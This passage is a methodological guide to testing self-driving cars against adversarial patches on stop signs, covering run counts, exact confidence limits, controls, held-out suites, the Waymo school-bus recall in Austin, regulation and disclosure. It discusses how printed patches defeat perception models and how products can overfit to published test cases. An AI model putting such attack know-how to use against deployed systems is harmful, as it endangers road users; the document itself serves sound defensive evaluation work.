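Successive frames show almost the same picture in the same light, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose a tester makes ten runs of 200 frames each, and the detector misses the sign in 95, 90, 5, 10, 85, 0, 100, 15, 90 and 10% of the frames, an average of 50%. Treating all 2,000 frames as independent gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval of 48% to 52%. That interval is too narrow, because the patch worked in five runs and failed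 in the other five, and another ten runs could easily split seven to three.

The simplest correction is to calculate one miss rate per run and treat those ten rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 44.6 points, so the standard error is 44.6/√10, or 14.1 points. With the usual small-sample multiplier of 2.26, the interval runs from 18% to 82%, about 15 times as wide as the first.

A tester can also keep the frames and add a term for how far frames from the same run deviate together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which deals with tests of language models, gives this clustered standard error as

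SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of frames, *s*ᵢ is 1 if the detector missed frame *i* and 0 otherwise, *s̄* is the average, and the sum covers all pairs of different frames from the same run. Here it gives 13.4 points, and the standard multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval of 24% to 76%. That is too narrow for ten runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that such estimates can be unreliable when there are few runs, so one number per run is the safer choice.

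For planning, a third formula gives the effective sample size:

*n*eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the example ρ is about 0.74, so the 2,000 frames are worth about 14 independent ones. Runs can be correlated too, because those from one afternoon share the light, the camera calibration and the driver. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of 300 runs in 15 sessions, which count as about 103 if ρ is 0.1. With the same correlation, 100 runs spread over two sessions count as 17, and 100 runs over ten sessions count as 53.

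The right unit to count depends on the claim. Shrestha and colleagues based the intervals for their decals on the three vehicles they tested instead of the 2,534 views. Fifty drives past one patch provide little evidence about other patches made by the same method. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, calculates that a claim about unfamiliar objects requires testing about 93 objects for a margin of 10 points. Repeating the test on the same few objects is no substitute for testing that many.

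### Exact limits for small numbers of runs

Once each run counts as a single pass or failure, exact binomial limits show which failure rates are compatible with the result. If the true failure rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05.

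| Runs, all passed | One-sided upper limit | Two-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 71% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

A team needs 59 runs without a failure to show, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. If the plan allows one failure, the team needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support the 5% claim, and it has to choose that plan before testing starts.

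Small samples often give reassuring results by luck. A car that fails on 5% of approaches still passes 20 in a row 36% of the time. A small sample can also leave the upper limit too high to rule out the rate in question. In the decal test, the upper limit was 13.3%, which did not exclude the simulated rate of 12.1%. In principle, 24 independent pairs of photographs without a success would have excluded it. Shrestha and colleagues recommend around 100, which leaves some margin for pictures that may not be independent because they share a camera position.

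Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than detecting a large problem. Five failures in 20 runs are compatible with any failure rate from 9% to 49%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* states that a margin of 10 percentage points either way requires about 100 runs per condition. Among the robot-hand papers that state the number of runs per condition, the median is 15.

### Three runs per cell

Outdoor tests often have only three runs per cell (a combination of artifact, car and conditions). If a patch fails in all three runs, its true success rate could be as high as 71%, and if it works in all three, the rate could be as low as 29% (exact two-sided 95% limits). Wang and colleagues wrote that they could not calculate the statistical significance of each cell in their tests of commercial cars because the three results in a cell never varied, but exact limits can be calculated even when all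 the results are the same.

Three runs with each sign are too few to show that a patch did anything, even in the clearest case, where the car fails in all three patched runs and in none of the three clean runs. If the patch had no effect and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, all three failures would fall in the patched group 1 time in 20. A split that uneven in either direction would occur 1 time in 10. With four runs of each sign, the chance of all four failures falling in one group, patched or clean, is 1 in 35.

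Adding many more runs takes a lot of time. Wang's team needed over two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs. At that pace, 59 runs with a single patch would take nearly three hours, and the lighting would change during that time.

Pooling cells can help if the team chooses which cells to combine before seeing the results. The FTE patches failed in all 30 of their runs on the commercial cars, which puts their average success rate below 9.5% (one-sided). This limit holds even if the rates differ between cells, as long as the runs are independent. The rate in any one cell could still be higher. A patch that works 60% of the time on one car would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

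Clean runs can also be pooled across cars. The cars recognised the clean signs in all 15 clean runs, while one patch worked in all three of its runs on one car. If the patch had no effect and this car recognises clean signs as reliably as the others, a split this extreme would occur by chance about 1 time in 800.

Pooling runs can also exaggerate precision. Two of the 30 attack cells worked on every run, for a total of 6 successes in 90 runs. Treating the 90 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 14% for the success rate. Counting cells instead, 2 out of 30, gives 0.8% to 22%. The second interval is more believable because the runs within each cell always agreed.

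### What to subtract from the success rate

A test of a patched sign needs at least two controls: the clean sign, and the sign with a plain patch of the same size and material. The following results are invented.

| Sign | Car failed to stop | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 of 20 runs | 5% |
| Plain grey patch | 4 of 20 runs | 20% |
| Computed patch | 12 of 20 runs | 60% |

The attack gain is 60% − 5%, or 55 percentage points. Covering part of the sign accounts for 15 of those points and the computed pattern for the other 40. By a standard approximation (Newcombe's method), the 95% interval for the pattern's effect runs from 10 to 62 points. The interval for covering runs from −7 to 37 points, so the grey patch may have made no difference.

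The choice of control can change the conclusion. One of Shrestha's printable decals made the model SegFormer-B0 miss 12.7% of the vehicles it had found without a decal. An ordinary cargo marking of the same size made it miss 0.1%, and a plain grey square made it miss 8.2%. The decal's effect was therefore 12.6 percentage points larger than the marking's but only 4.5 points larger than the square's. A team should use both a plain and a random control, and decide beforehand which one its main claim will rest on.

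If the car passes every run, the team also needs evidence that the test could have detected a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control for tests of language models, meaning a model already known to have the weakness. On a track, testers can cover the sign with a bag. If the car still stops at an empty junction, it may be using a map or its memory, so its passes with the patch are weak evidence about the detector.

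Kaur also shows why the strongest attack isn't always the best test. Suppose a patch defeats weak software on 90% of runs and good software on 10%. One pass then multiplies the odds that the software is good by nine. If the patch instead defeats good software on 85% of runs, five passes multiply those odds by only 7.6.

### Comparing two software versions

Detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate takes about 354 runs per version, according to the formula in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Matching the runs reduces the number needed. For example, two cars, one with each version, can take turns approaching the same sign from the same starting point. *Rho* (2026), a study of robot control, uses this method to keep changes in the surroundings from favouring one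 version.

The table shows invented results for 40 matched pairs.

| | Version B stops | Version B runs the sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A stops** | 22 | 2 |
| **Version A runs the sign** | 10 | 6 |

Version A failed in 16 of 40 runs and version B in 8. In 28 of the 40 matched pairs, both versions did the same thing, so those pairs don't show which is better. Of the other 12, only A failed in ten and only B in two. By McNemar's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the versions were equally good. A test that ignored the matching would give about 9%. For versions that differ by 20 percentage points in failure rate and disagree on 30% of pairs, as here, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends 57 pairs, since 40 would often miss the difference.

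Testers can further reduce the number of runs needed by using a graded score, such as how far from the line the car began to brake, instead of recording only whether it stopped. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a robot comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. The score has to measure something that matters, because earlier braking isn't an improvement if the car was already stopping comfortably.

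### Why the best patch does worse next time

Suppose a team screens 30 patches with ten runs each, and every patch truly works 30% of the time. The best-scoring patch will, by luck, succeed in about 61% of its runs on average. If the team reprints that patch and tests it again, its success rate will fall to around 30%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The final estimate should come only from runs made after the patch is chosen, and the same applies when a team picks the worst of nine lighting and speed setups.

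Validating the screening model doesn't remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a survey in which 21% of the papers tested their prediction model on held-out data, then used the original model's estimates to judge the option it had picked. A team testing adversarial patches would make the same mistake if it validated a simulator on photographs, then reported the simulated success rate of the patch that did best in simulation.

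Selection can also make a software update look better than it is. Suppose each of 100 borderline cases has a 30% chance of failure on any run. The old version fails about 30 of them, and the team saves those as a regression suite. If the new version is no better, it will fail only about 9 of the 30, and the update will seem to have fixed about 21 problems. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one exposes this, because the old version will also fail only about 9.

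### Stopping early

A team can save runs by stopping once the result is clear, but it needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. Checking an ordinary 5% significance test ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

The classic alternative is the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the team would accept a failure rate of 5% but not 30%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.30/0.05 = 6 after each failure and by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 after each pass, and rejects the car if the score reaches 19 or accepts it if the score falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a car with a 5% failure rate, or accepting one with a 30% failure rate, at roughly 5% each. If the car fails the first two runs, the score reaches 36 and the team rejects it. If it passes the first ten, the team accepts it. With one failure, acceptance takes 17 runs.

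The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a sequential comparison of robot programs that uses 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores. *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes that sequential tests must also allow for dependence between results, so ten passes on one sunny afternoon are weaker evidence than the test assumes. After stopping early, the team can't report the ordinary exact confidence limits, which assume a fixed number of runs.

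### Spending 100 runs

With 100 runs, a team can't measure every combination of artifact, speed and light. It can search widely first and then concentrate on what it finds. For the stop sign, the budget could look like this:

| Stage | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare post and covered sign, before and after each of two sessions | 8 | Checks for memory and confirms that the test can register a failure |
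| Nine pairwise setups, each with the clean sign, plain patch and computed patch | 27 | Finds setups in which the car may fail |
| Fresh runs, 20 with each of the three signs in the worst setup | 60 | Estimates the attack gain |
| Reserve | 5 | Replaces invalid runs |

If the car passes everything in the second stage, there is no worst setup to concentrate on, so the team can use all 60 fresh runs to test the computed patch across the nine setups. If the car passes those too, its average failure rate with that patch across the setups is below 5%, with 95% one-sided confidence. Correlation between runs in the same session makes the true limit higher, so four half-days are better than two full days if the track is available.

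A team comparing two software versions gets 50 matched pairs from its 100 runs, slightly fewer than the 57 recommended for a 20-point difference. It would do better to drop most of the controls and choose cases that the old version sometimes fails.

### Claims the results can support

One valid failure proves that the car can fail in those conditions, but not that the patch caused the failure. If the car passes all 20 clean runs, it has to fail at least 5 of 20 patched runs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided test.

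A matched comparison can show that version B does better than version A on the cases in the suite. Version B may still be worse elsewhere. For example, if its developers made it more sensitive to signs, it may now brake for a picture of a sign on a bus. The suite would reveal that only if it included such pictures.

More runs make the estimate of a suite's failure rate more precise, but that rate is not an accident rate, which also depends on how often each case occurs on the road and how often a failure in that case injures someone.

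Passing the suite also doesn't show that the car has no other failures. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to the cases the system will meet. A thousand passes with printed patches don't show how the car handles flickering signs. Even if the cases were drawn at random from ordinary driving, the 2,995 clean runs would only put the failure rate below 0.1%, and a fault at that rate could still be serious. At 0.1%, a car that comes to ten stop signs a day would run one about every 100 days. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* concludes that physical testing alone may not be enough for very rare failures, and that developers also need engineering analysis and other evidence.

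## Keeping the suite valid as systems and rules change

A suite that finds real weaknesses this year may find none next year, even if the product is no safer. The table shows the usual reasons and what a team can do about each.

| What changes | How it misleads the team | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The product's software | Old results describe a version that is no longer on the road | Record exact versions and rerun the main cases after each update |
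| The developer's training data | The product handles the published cases but still has the weakness | Keep some cases secret |
| The artifacts | A faded patch makes the car look better | Make new artifacts from the same recipe |
| The operating domain | The suite has no cases for the new roads, weather or speeds | Add cases on a schedule, partly from field incidents |

### Recording versions and replacing artifacts

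A version record needs to include camera firmware, maps and driver settings as well as the software's build number, because any of these can change how a car handles a sign. A robotaxi may also depend on staff who help it remotely, so the record should cover them too. An outside tester usually can't return a commercial car to its earlier software after an update, so the tester should run the main cases just before accepting the update or keep a second car on the old version.

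The test suite needs its own version number. If a car passes 36 of 40 cases and the team then adds ten hard ones, of which the car passes two, its score drops from 90% to 76% even though the car hasn't changed. Reporting results on the original 40 cases separately keeps scores comparable. If every recent version passes a case, the team can run it less often but shouldn't delete it, because a later update may bring back the fault it tests for.

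When a printed patch wears out, reprinting the same file restores the old test. Running the worn print and the reprint in the same session shows how much of a change in the score came from wear. To make a fresh patch with a different pattern, the team repeats the whole recipe (the method, surrogate models, range of simulated views and material) from a new random start. The fresh patch tests whether the car resists that kind of patch or only the one used in earlier tests. Recipes go out of date as products adopt new kinds of model, so the team should review its surrogates about once a year.

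### A public part and a held-out part

Part of the suite should be open to developers so they can see failures and fix them. The rest should stay hidden until a release decision. The two parts need different patterns, and ideally different signs and sites. If the open part uses a patch at 20 m and the hidden part uses the same patch at 30 m, training on the first will probably improve results on the second.

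Held-out cases lose value as developers receive results from them. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good builds, each of which passes 80% of 40 held-out cases on average. The highest-scoring build will pass about 91% by luck, and the developer will pick that one. Allowing one submission per release prevents this. Connected cars may also leak test cases by uploading what their cameras record, so an outside tester should assume that the manufacturer could have pictures of any patch the car has driven past.

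After each release decision, the team can move the used cases to the public part and make new ones. If it publishes a checksum of the hidden files beforehand, outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped the cases after seeing the results.

### A release decision

Suppose the current software fails to stop at some stop signs with adversarial patches, and the developer has trained a new version on photographs of the 30 patches in the suite. The new version stops at all 30. Before deciding on the release, the team makes 30 new patches by the same method and drives each version past all 60 patches once, in the same sessions. The results in this example are invented.

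| | Failed with the 30 old patches | Failed with the 30 fresh patches |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 12 | 13 |
| New version | 0 | 11 |

The new version has learned to handle the old patches, but there is little sign that it resists fresh ones made the same way. If both sets were equally hard for it, a split as uneven as 0 and 11 failures would occur about 1 time in 3,000. The current version failed about equally often with both sets, so the fresh patches aren't unusually strong and the old ones haven't faded.

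Developers routinely add known failures to the training data, which can produce this result even if no one intended to cheat.

With 11 failures in 30, the new version's true failure rate on such patches could be anywhere from 20% to 56%, so the team should keep the fault open and reject any claim that the update fixes it. Blocking the release would not protect anyone from these patches, because the new version did no worse than the software already on the road. But if the company planned to lift a restriction because of the fix, such as a ban on driving without a safety driver, it should keep the restriction.

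### Waymo's school-bus failures in Austin

Waymo's robotaxis had more failures after a fix. In Texas, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo described its robotaxis' failure to do this in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

According to that filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, misclassified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September.

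The fix stopped the cars from putting this courtesy ahead of staying still. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The filing doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell which situations they covered. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

On 20 November the school district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but that doesn't explain a video dated 1 December, which the district's police chief described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

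#### What Waymo tested with the district

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district's transport director says that Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session and that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, describes a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions. The session may therefore have been held to gather recordings for later development, with no pass rule.

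Even a perfect result in the parking lot would have been weak evidence. At five minutes per run, two cars could make 96 runs in four hours. If they passed every one, their failure rate could still be as high as 3% (one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a fleet that met 100 stopped buses a week would average three violations.

#### What recurred

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

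Waymo's November fix changed how the car weighed courtesy against staying still, so it would not have corrected a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a suite that tested only for the original software fault could have passed this car.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than on 20 November. There were about five weeks of school in that period, excluding holidays, so the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. Even if nothing had improved, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so it's impossible to tell from these counts whether the fix helped.

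NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The rate of violations may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period between the faulty release and the fix. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

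Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is a good sign, but citations undercount violations. For example, the first known case in Waymo's recall filing led to no citation.

At the time of the recall, Waymo also argued that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Human drivers do badly. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and the district's cameras record over 7,000 illegal passes a year. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encounters, which isn't public.

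### Turning field incidents into test cases

The first step after an incident is to write the test case in terms of what the car did. Here the car has to stop for the bus and stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm. A test that ended when the car first stopped would have missed the fault, because the cars failed after stopping.

The team should then run the case on the software that failed in the field. If that software passes, the case is missing a condition that contributed to the failure. For instance, the parking lot may have lacked the passing traffic and multiple lanes of the January incident. Once the case reproduces the failure, the team can vary the make of bus, its lights, the road layout and the behaviour of other cars, and keep some of the variations hidden. The team should also show recorded scenes to remote assistants and measure how often they answer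 wrongly, since their answers can decide what the car does.

Related situations belong in the held-out part. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 after some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and some entered closed freeway lanes. The hand-signal failures may have a different cause from the school-bus failures, but a team that had generalised from buses to "stay stopped until released" would have had a reason to test police signals months earlier.

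A quarterly review is a sensible minimum, with an extra one before the product enters a new city or type of road. Incidents can also shrink the operating domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow but fail to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. During such a restriction, a team should add a test of whether the car obeys the new limits. It should also keep the flood cases, which it will need again before lifting the limits.

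### What the rules require

#### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI parts of a vehicle, manage their datasets, test those parts, argue in writing that they are safe, and monitor them in use. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It doesn't supply a set of adversarial cases or a pass rate, so a developer could follow it with a strong test suite or a fairly weak one.

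#### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They come as two legal texts because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other text is a technical regulation that countries such as the US would have to write into their own law, so it doesn't yet bind Waymo in Austin.

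The technical regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also show that each method gives credible results, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, and report serious occurrences after release.

The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as the co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This avoids a fixed list of track tests, which would soon become a public suite that every developer trained for. But two manufacturers can submit very different evidence, and an authority has to judge whether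 either is enough.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's list of further work in May 2026 still included system updates, their thresholds and the practical side of monitoring. Waymo's August 2025 release shows why the threshold for updates matters. It changed how the cars predicted other road users, which made them behave incorrectly around school buses. A rule that required retesting only the changed function could have missed this fault. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), published by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

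#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

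The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards and the provider's judgement, and sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars covered by EU type-approval law. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes later vehicle rules. A car maker that tests patched stop signs in 2028 will therefore probably do so because of vehicle regulation or its own safety case.

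### Publishing artifacts

The best reason to publish artifact files is that other teams can then check the results. Wang's team had to rebuild three sign attacks before testing them on commercial cars, because none had public code. The shirts Niederhut made from published pictures all failed. In both cases, readers can't be sure whether a failure came from the original attack or the copy. Public files also let outsiders discover that a plain patch works just as well, a result the original researchers may not have wanted to find.

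The argument against sharing a patch file is that someone could print and use it. For stop signs this risk is easy to overstate, since anyone can already cover a sign with a bag. The risk is more serious when a patch reliably affects a widely sold car model, because anyone with a printer could repeat the attack on thousands of vehicles. Passers-by might also find it harder to recognise a patch that makes cars brake for no reason as sabotage than a covered sign.

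Publishing the test files also shows developers what their systems will be tested on. This is welcome if they use the files to fix the underlying weakness, but it makes the files nearly useless for measuring later versions of those systems.

These concerns apply to different materials, so a team can publish some and withhold others. It can publish the scoring rules, control patches, full results and retired artifacts straight away. It can hold back a file that works on a current product until the manufacturer has had time to respond, and have another laboratory check the file under an agreement in the meantime. The recipe is a harder decision because both researchers and attackers would need it to make fresh cases. A team may reasonably delay publishing it if the attack is cheap, reliable and dangerous.

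### Telling the manufacturer

A team that finds a dangerous failure should contact the manufacturer before publishing, preferably through its security or safety reporting channel. The report should identify the car and software version, and include the artifact's specification, the logs, the number of runs and the results of the benign and plain-patch controls. Without those controls, the manufacturer can dismiss the failure as glare or a badly placed sign. The team should also propose a publication date. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days to fix a software flaw, though retraining and validating a perception model may take longer.

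If people are in immediate danger, the regulator should be told at the same time as the company. Austin's school district sent its complaint to Waymo, and four days later NHTSA was asking the company whether it had paused service at student pick-up and drop-off times or fixed the software (email in Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Publishing results without naming the product, as Wang's team did with the four cars it tested, reduces the risk of misuse but prevents owners from finding out whether their car is affected. One compromise is to withhold the name until the manufacturer releases a fix or the agreed date passes. When the manufacturer says the fault is fixed, the team should test the update with the reported artifact and with several new ones made from the same recipe, and publish both results.
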